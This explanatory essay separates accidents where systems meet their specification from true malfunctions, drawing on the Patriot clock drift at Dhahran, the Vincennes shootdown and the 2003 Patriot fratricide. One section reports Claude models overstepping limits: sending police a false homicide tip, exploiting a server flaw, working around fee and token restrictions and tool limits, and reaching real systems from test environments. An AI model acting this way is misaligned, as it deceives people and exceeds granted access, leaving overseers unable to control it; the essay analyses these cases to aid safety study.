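# Accidents in which AI works as designed: how they differ from malfunctions, and why military use makes them likely

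## What does it mean for a machine to work as designed and still cause an accident?

An accident without malfunction is unintended harm caused by a machine that met its specification (the explicit statement of what it must do), in circumstances or with effects its designers did not foresee. In the more familiar case of a malfunction, a part, a line of code or a connection fails, and the machine departs from its specification. Investigators usually look for a broken component first, and sometimes they find none. The subject has become more important as armed forces hand more work to artificial intelligence (AI), especially recognising objects in sensor data and choosing or recommending what to attack.

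A collision at sea shows how malfunctions get confused with accidents in which software works as designed. On August 21, 2017, the American warship USS John McCain hit an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, and ten sailors died. The US Navy at first blamed the crew, and its report said the ship's software had performed flawlessly, but later investigations pointed to problems with the navigation software. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software in military accidents, explains that investigators typically say software has failed only when the code does not meet its performance requirements, and that an interface can meet those requirements and still mislead its users.

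### Specification, error, fault and failure

Engineers have a standard vocabulary for all this, though it leaves some gaps. In ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2017), a dictionary that three standards bodies publish jointly, an accident is anything unplanned that kills, injures or sickens people, harms the environment, or damages or destroys equipment or property. Nothing in that definition requires a broken part. A specification is a document that describes, completely and in a form that someone can check, what a system must do. It is narrower than what the designers wanted, and it may have little to do with what a user wants on a given day. Much of the danger enters at this stage. *Machine Failing* cites a study of military aviation mishaps which put 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions in the concept phase, before anyone writes code. (For systems that learn from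 examples, the document may hardly describe the behaviour that matters.)

The remaining terms, error, fault and failure, describe a sequence. A programmer makes an error, which is a human action that produces an incorrect result. Engineers also use "error" for a wrong value inside the machine. The programmer's error leaves a fault, or bug, in the program, such as an incorrect step or data definition. Under certain conditions, running the faulty code can cause a failure, "an externally visible deviation from the system's specification". A fault can therefore remain in a program for years without causing a failure. ISO/IEC/IEEE add in a note that specifications can contain faults too. A machine that follows a faulty specification exactly does not deviate from it, so by this definition it has not failed, even if it does damage.

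Hardware and software go wrong differently. Electropedia's *failure* (2020), an entry in the international vocabulary of electrical engineering, defines failure as an event and fault as a state, but does not apply the concept of failure to items made only of software. The reason is probably a difference that Khlaaf (2023) explains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. Hardware components fail at random, at rates engineers can measure. Software does not wear out, and its failures have a definite cause in the design and recur until someone changes the design.

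The ISO/IEC/IEEE dictionary has no entry for "malfunction", although its definition of "mean time to repair" relies on the word. Officials use it loosely. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons listed malfunctions as one cause of failure, alongside human error, breakdowns in human-machine interaction, software coding errors and enemy cyber attacks. That list treats coding errors as separate from malfunctions. It makes more sense to include them, since a bad line of code and a cracked circuit board both make a machine do something other than what its specification requires.

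### Three questions to ask of any accident

1. Did the system meet its specification?
2. Did the specification serve the designers' purpose?
3. Did the behaviour match what the operators intended in that situation?

A malfunction fails the first. An accident without malfunction passes the first and fails the second or the third.

An alarm clock that stays silent at seven because its buzzer is dead has malfunctioned. A more common mishap, which Scharre (2016) mentions in passing in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, is setting the alarm for p.m. instead of a.m. In that case the clock meets its specification, which is a sensible one, and fails only the third question, because it rings twelve hours later than its owner wanted.

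Khlaaf gives the example of a driverless car that must move into the correct lane for a coming turn. If the specification required nothing more, the car could cut across in front of a lorry and cause a crash while fully meeting the specification. Khlaaf derives a separate safety requirement that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Khlaaf's wider complaint is that AI developers equate safety with a system doing what its makers intended, whereas safety engineers also ask what harm the system can cause when it does what they intended.

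The word "failure" causes confusion here because writers define it differently. ISO/IEC/IEEE define it as not meeting the specification. Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, defines it as a loss of effective control, in which the system no longer behaves as its human operator intends. The wrongly set clock has failed by Scharre's definition but not by the engineers'. Scharre's definition covers everything a commander is likely to care about, but it groups broken sensors with mistaken assumptions, and replacing a part can fix only the sensor.

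### In, on and out of the loop

The harm any of these causes depends partly on whether a person can stop the machine. Scharre distinguishes three degrees of control. With a human *in the loop*, the machine performs a task, then waits for a person's approval before continuing. With a human *on the loop*, the machine carries on unless a supervisor halts it. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody can observe the machine and intervene in time, and people find out only afterwards what it did.

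On-the-loop supervision is weaker in practice than it sounds because communicating, recognizing that something is wrong, and deciding what to do all take time. Scharre calls the harm a system can do between the moment it starts acting wrongly and the moment someone stops it its "damage potential". This grows with the hazard of the task and the length of the delay. If a gun fires at the wrong targets every ten seconds and its supervisor needs a minute to understand and react, there will be about six wrong engagements. If a person had to approve each shot, they could refuse the second after seeing the first go wrong. In the extreme case, Scharre describes a weapon with nobody in the loop that keeps attacking until its magazine is empty, while others of the same type do the same thing for the same reason.

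These degrees of control underlie the official definitions. The 2012 directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Its stated aim was to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced that directive. Other governments may use different terms, since international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

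A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update to the American definition within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). CSIS wants the definition to cover not only drones and missiles but also the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. Such software is usually called a decision-support system when it only recommends and a person decides. In July 2026, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* pointed out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict how troops use them.

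### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile struck a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A battery of Patriots, the Army's mobile air-defence system, was guarding the nearby air base but never engaged the Scud. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reported that May that the attack had also wounded 97 people. The fullest account is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress.

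When a Patriot radar detects an object that might be a Scud, the computer uses the object's velocity and the time of the last detection to predict where it should appear next. It then processes only a limited area of sky around that point, called the range gate. The system treats an object inside the gate as a Scud and filters out anything outside it. If the time is wrong, the gate is therefore in the wrong place.

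The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and to get seconds the software multiplied the count by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has no exact form. It begins 0.000 and then repeats the group 1100 for ever. The computer's registers, the small stores in which it does arithmetic, held only 24 binary digits, which left room for 23 after the point and so for five of those groups. The missing tail is the same endless pattern moved twenty places to the right, or 0.1 divided by 2^20. Each tick of the clock thus came out short by about 0.000000095 seconds. In 100 hours there are 3,600,000 ticks:

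3,600,000 × 0.1 ÷ 2^20 = 360,000 ÷ 1,048,576 = 0.3433 seconds.

That matches the figure in GAO's report. The report also gives a shift of 687 metres at 100 hours, which implies a Scud flying at about 2,000 metres per second. But elsewhere it puts the Scud's speed at about 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 metres per second, which would make the shift about 575 metres.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in GAO's table (metres) | Shift at 3,750 mph (metres) |
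|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 46 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 115 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 276 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 575 |

The discrepancy does not change the outcome. Patriot officials told GAO that the system loses a Scud once the gate has shifted by 50 percent, which happens after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

Skeel, a computer scientist, points out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992) that this explanation is incomplete, because tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If both times run slow by the same proportion, subtracting one from the other almost cancels the error. For pulses one second apart, the remaining error would be about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud moves less than two millimetres. Skeel found that the problem came from an attempted improvement. During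 the Gulf deployment, programmers had added a more accurate way of converting clock time, because ballistic missiles fly so fast. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not add it to all of them. The software then subtracted a truncated time from an accurate one, so the full error of a third of a second remained.

On February 11, two weeks before the attack, the Army's Patriot project office received Israeli data showing that the gate shifted by 20 percent after eight hours of continuous running. Officials assumed that other crews did not run their batteries for so long. They released a software correction on February 16, but they never used the Israeli figures to work out when a battery would stop tracking altogether. At that rate, the shift would reach 50 percent and tracking would fail after twenty hours. On February 21 they warned users that "very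 long run times" could shift the gate, without saying how long that was. Switching the system off and on would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

Whether this was a malfunction depends first on what the specification required. The designers had built Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour, and to stay in one place for only a few hours so that the enemy would not find it. Ladkin (2015), in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, points out that GAO never states whether the requirements included a time limit. If they demanded accurate tracking for as long as the power was on, the battery broke its specification. If they set a limit of a few hours, the Army was using the battery outside that limit, and the battery did not break its specification.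 If they did not mention running time, it is unclear whether the battery broke its specification.

The drift would have done little harm if the system had been used as its designers intended. After four hours the clock is off by about 0.014 seconds, and an aircraft flying at 1,500 miles per hour covers roughly 9 metres in that time.

Skeel's finding still makes malfunction the better description. Whoever wrote the better conversion presumably meant it to be used wherever the program needed it, and a missed call is a coding fault however long the battery was supposed to run. But the missed call was only one of several things that had to go wrong. Ladkin identifies two design flaws, the poor representation of the number and the measurement of time from when the system was switched on, and argues that fixing either one would have prevented the failure. (Ladkin also says the battery fired and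 missed, which GAO's account contradicts.) On this view, counting causes gives no reason to rank one flaw above the other. Restarting the system that morning would also have prevented the failure. *Machine Failing* emphasises the distance between the Army's crews and the contractors who wrote their software: the specialists knew about the drift and had a patch, but gave it low priority because they did not believe anyone would leave a Patriot running for that long.

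## How does this differ from a malfunction, and does the difference hold for systems that learn?

An accident in which AI works as designed can do the same damage as a malfunction, but it leaves different evidence and needs different remedies. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, imagine an electricity company whose software shifts production between power plants to profit from price changes. Prices soar during a long heat wave, and the software, whose algorithm does not factor in wear, changes output so often that it pushes the turbines past their physical limits. In the fifth week dozens of turbines fail, causing blackouts.

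### Five practical differences

Investigators would find plenty of broken parts here, but the software's behaviour caused the damage. The software's log would contain only valid commands, each a sensible way to make money at that moment. After a malfunction, a log is more likely to contain an error code, a missing reading or an output that does not follow from the input. Investigators can also replay the recorded inputs on a second copy of the machine. If the copy behaves differently, the original probably had a broken part. Otherwise, the cause is probably in the code or the design, and investigators should be able to tell which by comparing the behaviour with the specification.

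Backups protect against random breakdowns. If a computer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down during a mission, and its backup has the same chance independently, both will break down about once in a million missions. But if both have the same design flaw, a situation that makes one fail will make the other fail too. Europe lost its first Ariane 5 rocket this way on June 4, 1996. A number related to the rocket's horizontal speed grew too large for the space that the navigation software reserved for it. The backup computer shut down, and the main one did the same within a tenth of a second. Both were following a specification that required a shutdown after any such error. The official inquiry board found that the engineers had prepared only for random hardware failures.

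A clean record is good evidence that random breakdowns are rare. After 3,000 runs without one, an engineer can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000, because a higher rate would produce a record that clean less than 5 percent of the time. But the calculation assumes that future runs resemble past ones, and that assumption failed in both earlier examples. The Ariane software had worked well on the older Ariane 4, which built up horizontal speed more slowly, and the imaginary electricity company had never faced such a heat wave.

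**Remedy.** New turbines would restore the power supply in Arnold and Toner's example but leave the cause of the accident in place. *The Role of Normware in Trustworthy and Explainable AI* (Sileno, Boer and van Engers, 2018) distinguishes implementation faults, such as bugs, from design faults, in which the designers did not consider some situation. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program satisfies stated constraints, can prevent bugs, but only if somebody stated the right constraints. Sileno and colleagues consider design faults inescapable because the real environment is always richer than the designers' model of it. In their example, a planning program asked to catch as many fish as possible with as little effort as possible recommends fishing with bombs. The code needs no correction, but the owner has to add a constraint that nobody thought to state. Such additions may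 cover only the last accident. Arnold and Toner's electricity company had installed a filter for false data after an earlier blackout, but the filter did not address wear.

A cracked circuit board affects one machine, but a design flaw is in every copy, so all the copies that meet the same conditions can go wrong together. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that failures may become correlated in this way when essential institutions depend on shared models.

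Coding faults count as malfunctions, but in some ways they resemble design flaws more than they resemble a cracked circuit board. Every copy of the software has the fault, so a backup running the same code will not help, and a clean record may mean only that the triggering condition has not yet occurred. Programmers can correct a bug by consulting the specification, whereas correcting a design flaw means deciding what the specification should have required.

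### Reliability and safety

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long argued that people confuse reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it consistently does what its specification requires, whereas safety is a property of the whole system, including its operators and surroundings. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) applies this distinction to AI. High reliability is not sufficient for safety, because accidents happen in systems whose components all work perfectly. It is not always necessary either. Weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but fresh measurements correct them and pilots train for sudden changes, so a wrong forecast need not endanger the aircraft. Dobbe's example of a reliable component doing harm is accurate facial recognition used by people who want to marginalise a group. That is deliberate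 misuse rather than an accident, so the overworked turbines are a better example.

More reliable optimisation can even make a bad specification more dangerous. Sienicki and Sienicki explain when this happens by comparing two scores. For each course of action π that a system could take, let G_H(π) be its value by the standard people care about, and G_S(π) its value by the standard in the specification. Suppose the two scores never differ by more than ε. Let π_H be the best action by the human standard and π_S the best by the specified one, which the system chooses. Then

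G_H(π_H) ≤ G_S(π_H) + ε ≤ G_S(π_S) + ε ≤ G_H(π_S) + 2ε.

The system's choice is therefore worse than the best available by at most 2ε, provided the error is small for every possible action, including untested ones. Suppose the electricity company tests 20 production schedules and finds that profit and true value never differ by more than $1 million. An untested schedule might bring the highest profit, $30 million, while destroying turbines worth $80 million. A weak optimiser might never find that schedule, but a strong one would find and choose it.

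The car industry has separate standards for the two problems. ISO 26262, first published in 2011, deals with hazards that arise when a car's electrical or electronic systems malfunction. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise without such a malfunction. These hazards occur because the specification left something out or because a component, such as a camera or a recognition program, was not capable enough for the situation. Under this standard, manufacturers should reduce the hazardous situations they know about and search for ones they do not.

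Another of Arnold and Toner's invented cases shows why a manufacturer needs both standards. A driverless taxi slows down automatically when it detects a human face close to the windscreen, and it passes tests in which engineers step in front of it. Then city buses start carrying advertisements for a Bruce Springsteen tour, and the taxis brake for the printed face, causing thousands of collisions. ISO 21448 covers this kind of accident, whereas ISO 26262 would apply if a camera had failed.

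### Rival classifications of AI accidents

Writers on AI have not agreed on how to classify accidents. Scharre counts any loss of effective control as a failure, whatever the cause.

Arnold and Toner use three categories. In a failure of robustness, abnormal or unexpected inputs cause the system to malfunction. In a failure of specification, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator intended. In a failure of assurance, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs. The robustness category is broad. It includes a chemical plant whose sensors a windstorm has disrupted, and also a skin-cancer app that has no broken parts but performs poorly on dark skin because its developers trained it mainly on data from northern Europe. An assurance failure explains why nobody stopped the harm that one of the other failures started, so an accident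 can easily involve both.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) divides risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks arise from interactions in which no single participant is at fault. A mistake is harm that a system causes without knowing that it will. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. If the system knows that its developers would not want the result and acts anyway, the problem is misalignment. A log of commands may look the same in both cases, which makes it hard for an investigator to tell them apart.

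Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, use "malfunction" much more broadly. They study loss of control, in which people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system, and treat malfunction as a necessary condition for it. They divide malfunctions into misalignment and "pure malfunction". Misalignment covers any case in which a system's goals, and therefore its actions, deviate from what people intended, so the program that recommended fishing with bombs would probably count. Even their example of a pure malfunction seems to involve an unfamiliar input rather than a broken part. When users asked some early GPT language models about a particular string of characters, the models explained the word "distribute" instead, because the string was so rare that they had never used it.

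Sienicki and Sienicki come closest to separating accidents from malfunctions. They call harm "accidental" if it is unintended, whether or not a component malfunctions. A system may do harm while doing its task effectively, because it does the task badly, or because conditions have changed since training.

Three simple cases bring out the differences:

| | A damaged sensor sends false readings | An intact vision system misreads an unfamiliar object | A system reaches its stated goal in a harmful way |
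|---|---|---|---|
| Scharre | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Arnold and Toner | Robustness failure | Robustness failure | Specification failure |
| Google DeepMind | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake or misalignment |
| Stix and colleagues | Pure malfunction | Pure malfunction | Misalignment, a kind of malfunction |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | Accident through poor execution | Accident through changed conditions | Accident through effective execution |

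The choice of definition affects incident counts. Under the definition Stix and colleagues use, a list of AI malfunctions would include almost every harmful surprise. If the list were limited to broken parts and bugs, it would be much shorter and would leave out most of what worries people about AI.

### The objection from systems that learn

This distinction depends on someone being able to state the specification, which is usually possible for a conventional program. For a system based on machine learning, developers choose examples or a score to maximise, and an automatic procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs score well. The code fully describes the training procedure but very little of the resulting behaviour. "It worked as designed" may then mean only that the training ran correctly and the computers made no arithmetic errors, which can be true of both an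 excellent model and a dreadful one.

If a learned system's specification is whatever its developers wanted, then every harmful surprise departs from the specification, and no accidents without malfunction remain. The distinction seems to become empty however one defines "specification".

This objection only partly succeeds, because people can write a specification for a model without describing its every output. A buyer might require a detector to recognise 99 percent of pedestrians in daylight, on streets like those in an agreed test. The detector could then miss 100 of 10,000 pedestrians and still meet the specification, but not 500. An investigator looking into one death would therefore also need the detector's overall record, because a single miss cannot show whether the detector met the specification.

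Suppose the miss happened at night, when the detector faced data unlike its training data, a difference known as distribution shift. Arnold and Toner would say that the detector malfunctioned. But if nobody required it to work in the dark, it did not depart from its specification, and the error was to use it there. ISO 21448 covers such cases, in which a component has no faults but is still not capable enough.

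An accuracy requirement can omit much of what experts expect from a system. Sileno and colleagues treat machine learning separately from bugs and design faults, partly because experts can find a statistical inference unacceptable even before it has any consequences. Doctors would doubt a diagnosis of appendicitis based on the length of the patient's little toe, however often the program was right.

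The objection is strongest for general-purpose models, which people use for tasks nobody listed in advance. Developers can give such a model instructions and train it towards general principles, but testers cannot fully check whether it is honest or careful. Without a written requirement that someone can check, it is unclear whether the system met its specification.

### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

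In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed several cases that are hard to classify. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action by its Claude models: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to get around limits in the model's own web tool. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

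A Claude model was assigned to invent example tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages. On a police department's page for tips about an unsolved murder, it submitted a made-up tip, which the police later found marked as spam. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in anywhere, open accounts, give personal data, buy things or send anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

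The model did nothing those instructions forbade, unless a false tip counts as destructive. On that reading, this would be an accident without malfunction, caused by a gap in the specification. But if the specification also includes the general aim that Claude should be honest, the model departed from it. Under Arnold and Toner's scheme, the incident would probably be both a specification failure and an assurance failure, the latter because Anthropic did not discover the July 18 tip until September 28.

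The cases involving fees and tokens differ because the model got around a restriction. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. A useful agent has to get past ordinary obstacles, so training may well reward persistence, and training that ran as planned could produce too much of it.

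The practical differences are easier to apply here than the definitions. Anthropic had no part to replace, so it responded with redesign. It turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations and built tools to block such actions, and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that it was also modifying Claude's training. It is less clear whether every copy shares the problem. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so copies share a tendency that may appear in one run and not in another.

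Some earlier incidents combined a fault in one component with normal behaviour in another. During cybersecurity exercises, Claude models reached out of their test environments and attacked real systems. The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out* reported that Anthropic blamed infrastructure and operational errors, not misalignment. A misconfiguration had left a path open, and Anthropic argued that the models reasonably took the real systems for simulations. One model, however, recognised that its target had nothing to do with the exercise and stopped without being told to. Anthropic later searched its recent evaluations for similar problems. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that models had used various misconfigurations, without compromising any outside system. The test environment was faulty, but the models may have been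 doing the exercise much as instructed. Describing what each component did is often more informative than giving the whole accident one label.

### Can a machine fail?

Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?* rejects the idea that AI systems fail, arguing that their outputs follow from their algorithms and code unless they are hacked or suffer a strictly technical malfunction. On this view, if soldiers kill a child because software misidentified a stick as a gun, the software worked as designed and the people were at fault. The reasoning is partly legal. Armed forces accept that machines are not responsible entities under the laws of war, so a machine can neither apply the law nor fail to apply it, whether its output is right or wrong.

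This may be sound as law, but it does not settle the engineering question. Bridges have no legal responsibilities either, yet engineers still say that they fail. A detector that falls short of its required accuracy has failed in the same sense, even if its code ran perfectly.

The article is more persuasive about what users need to know. A program might mark any object approaching at more than 300 knots as a threat. Airliners often fly faster than that, sometimes towards military installations, so the rule is dangerous in airspace that civilian and military aircraft share. An operator who sees only a red mark on a screen doesn't know the rule and so can't allow for it. The article accepts that operators could not be fully to blame for assumptions they were unaware of.

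Dobbe has the opposite worry, that describing harm as unintended excuses developers too easily. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, by 96 experts, grouped reliability problems, bias and loss of control as malfunctions that can cause serious harm even when users intend none. Dobbe objects that the report leaves unclear whose intentions matter. Ordinary users cannot be expected to spot flaws in a model, but developers can foresee a kind of malfunction once it has appeared in use, and they should be responsible for preventing it.

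The same criticism applies to accidents without malfunction, because the definition refers to what designers did not foresee, which may include things they easily could have. Before the Dhahran attack, the Army already had Israeli measurements of the Patriot's drift. Forms are so common on web pages that anyone sending a model to perform tasks on random pages could have expected it to fill in one with real consequences. Now that Anthropic has published the case, another company whose model sends the police a false tip would have less excuse for not foreseeing it, even if nothing malfunctioned.

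## What do the air-defence shootdowns of 1988 and 2003 show?

Official inquiries into air-defence accidents describe in detail how accurate machines and trained crews can together shoot down the wrong aircraft. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, both cases of fratricide (mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces). The computers in all three cases followed rules that programmers had written, so it is easier to say what they were supposed to do than for a system that learns.

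### Iran Air Flight 655

The fullest account of the 1988 case is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), which most writers call the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. The published version includes comments by two officers senior to him: General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

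The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a long-range radar to computers, display screens and missiles. On the morning of July 3 the ship was in the Strait of Hormuz, fighting Iranian gunboats after some had shot at its helicopter. At 6:47 Greenwich time, Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with the Iranian air force. The ship's radar detected it almost immediately, 47 nautical miles away. The airliner climbed normally and stayed inside its 20-mile-wide air corridor, about three and a half miles from the centre line.

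Warships try to identify aircraft with a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The ship sends a radio query, and equipment on the aircraft replies with a code. Flight 655 replied with 6760, in a mode that any aircraft can use. About three minutes after take-off, an operator on the Vincennes also saw the code 1100 in a different mode. American intelligence had linked that code to Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator announced a possible F-14, and a colleague attached that label to Flight 655's symbol on a large screen.

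The second code probably came from another aircraft. Aegis's central computers recorded only 6760 for the airliner throughout the flight. The operator's equipment read replies from a limited area, or gate, which stayed in place until someone moved it. The operator selected the airliner as it left the runway, then left the gate over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the reply. The Vincennes's gate stayed in place as designed, whereas at Dhahran, less than three years later, a software fault put the Patriot's range gate in the wrong place.

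Crowe argued that the captain, Will Rogers, would have had to treat the aircraft as a threat even if nobody had mentioned an F-14, because American ships in the Gulf had orders to treat every aircraft coming from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". The crew had airline timetables, but the flight left 27 minutes late. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers acknowledged the remark. The ship broadcast repeated warnings on two emergency frequencies and got no answer. The pilot was busy with the climb and with two air traffic control centres, and was probably not listening.

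### How the crew came to believe that the airliner was descending

Aegis measured the airliner's altitude correctly, and the figure rose steadily from take-off. But the large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude, so crew members had to read it from small numerical displays on their own consoles. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to remember an earlier reading and compare it with the current one. Conditions on the ship made this difficult. After one of its two main guns jammed, the ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointing at the gunboats, throwing books and equipment off the desks.

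When the airliner was between 15 and 12 nautical miles away, a petty officer who coordinated information about aircraft began to report over the crew's voice channel that it was descending. Crist noted that this petty officer's console must have shown a climb. The officer advising Rogers on air threats also had the correct altitude on a console in front of them, but passed on the report without checking it. Rogers turned the firing key at 6:54:05, 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet.

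The ship's data tapes allowed investigators to compare what crew members remembered with what Aegis had measured:

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes (feet) | Altitude a crew member remembered (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 |
| 10 | 12,950 | 7,800 |

The remembered figures are too high at long range and too low at short range, so they show a descent when the aircraft was climbing. The first and last came from the same operator, who told investigators of the 7,800 feet, "That, I haven't been able to get out of my mind". Yet the warnings this operator had been broadcasting to the aircraft on the military frequency gave its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, then 9,000.

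Fogarty's report offers several explanations. The petty officer may have confused altitude with range, or called out only the range. A listener could have mistaken ranges falling from eleven to nine miles for altitudes in thousands of feet. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are convinced of a story unconsciously distort new information to fit it. Another crew member remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which was the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit it, so some memories may have come from watching the wreckage fall.

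Investigators also considered whether the crew had looked at the wrong aircraft. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the track number 4474, then switched to 4131, the number that the frigate USS Sides was using for it. A British warship later used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone who then called up 4474 would have seen that aircraft's altitude, and one operator did so for five seconds. The report concluded that the data link had not mixed up the two aircraft. Investigators could not determine what Rogers and the two senior advisers had selected on their consoles, because nobody could extract that data.

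Crowe called the altitude error "by far the most puzzling mistake", and the investigation never fully explained it. It also did not confirm which aircraft had sent the code 1100. The senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Crowe thought a correct figure was unlikely to have changed the outcome, given everything else that worried the captain, but Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal.

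The crew of the Sides saw the airliner climbing. At least one person on board took it for a commercial flight, and another judged it no threat to the ship. But the Sides was not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft was not heading towards it. The crew's judgements therefore show that people could interpret the data correctly, but not that they would have done so in Rogers's position.

### Did Aegis work as designed?

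Fogarty wrote that Aegis had performed excellently and that "it functioned as designed". He added that the ship might not have fired if Rogers had relied only on what the computers showed. Crowe agreed that Aegis had performed as designed, and pointed out that its makers had never advertised it as able to identify types of aircraft.

The American military was judging its own equipment and people, which is a reason for caution. But the tapes contradicted the military's first public account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe had initially said the aircraft was diving, outside its normal corridor and flying at more than 500 miles per hour. Fogarty found that it was climbing, inside the corridor and flying slower than that. A report written only to protect the Navy would be unlikely to include these findings.

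One of 16 components in the IFF antenna had no power, another was slightly below standard, and the crew had to switch between voice channels because the quality was poor. But the report concluded that no maintenance problem in Aegis contributed to the accident.

Aegis therefore appears to have met its specification, but it is less clear that the specification suited the Persian Gulf. According to the report, the Navy's tools for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones were mainly for the open ocean, and its weapons could often hit targets farther away and sooner than its sensors could evaluate them. Crowe blamed geography rather than the system, but a specification can cover conditions such as an airport close to a battle.

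Most of the report's recommendations dealt with matters such as training, combat stress, the ship's watch organisation and airline routes over the Gulf, but a few concerned the design of Aegis. Fogarty wanted the large screens to show altitude and the IFF gate to follow whichever aircraft an operator had selected. Crowe suggested that the screens also show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, so that nobody would need to remember an earlier reading. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci also promised psychological tests for Aegis operators. Carlucci and Crowe attributed the mistakes to the pressure of combat rather than negligence, and nobody in the Navy faced discipline. Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran, for starting the gunfight and letting an airliner fly into it.

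### Why Patriot had an automatic mode

In 2003 the Patriot system, which had failed to engage a Scud at Dhahran in 1991, fired when it should not have. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this happened. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years and led the laboratory's study of the accidents.

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the battery fires unless an operator stops it. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Commanders facing a nuclear attack would accept a high risk of mistakes, and there would be little at that height to confuse with a missile. Patriot works in lower airspace, among friendly aircraft. Hawley calls its rules "brittle",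 meaning they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

The Army originally told crews not to use the automatic mode, and Hawley's early research had supported that advice for defence against aircraft. But ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for people to carry out every step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic during the 1991 Gulf War. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army concluded afterwards that the mode worked. It then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about the dangers. After the 2003 accidents, a specialist on the Army's investigating team told Hawley that he had predicted everything that happened in that paper.

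### The Tornado

In March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery's computer classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Such missiles home in on radar signals, so the crew believed their battery was the target. The rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. They accepted the classification and fired, killing the Tornado's two crew members.

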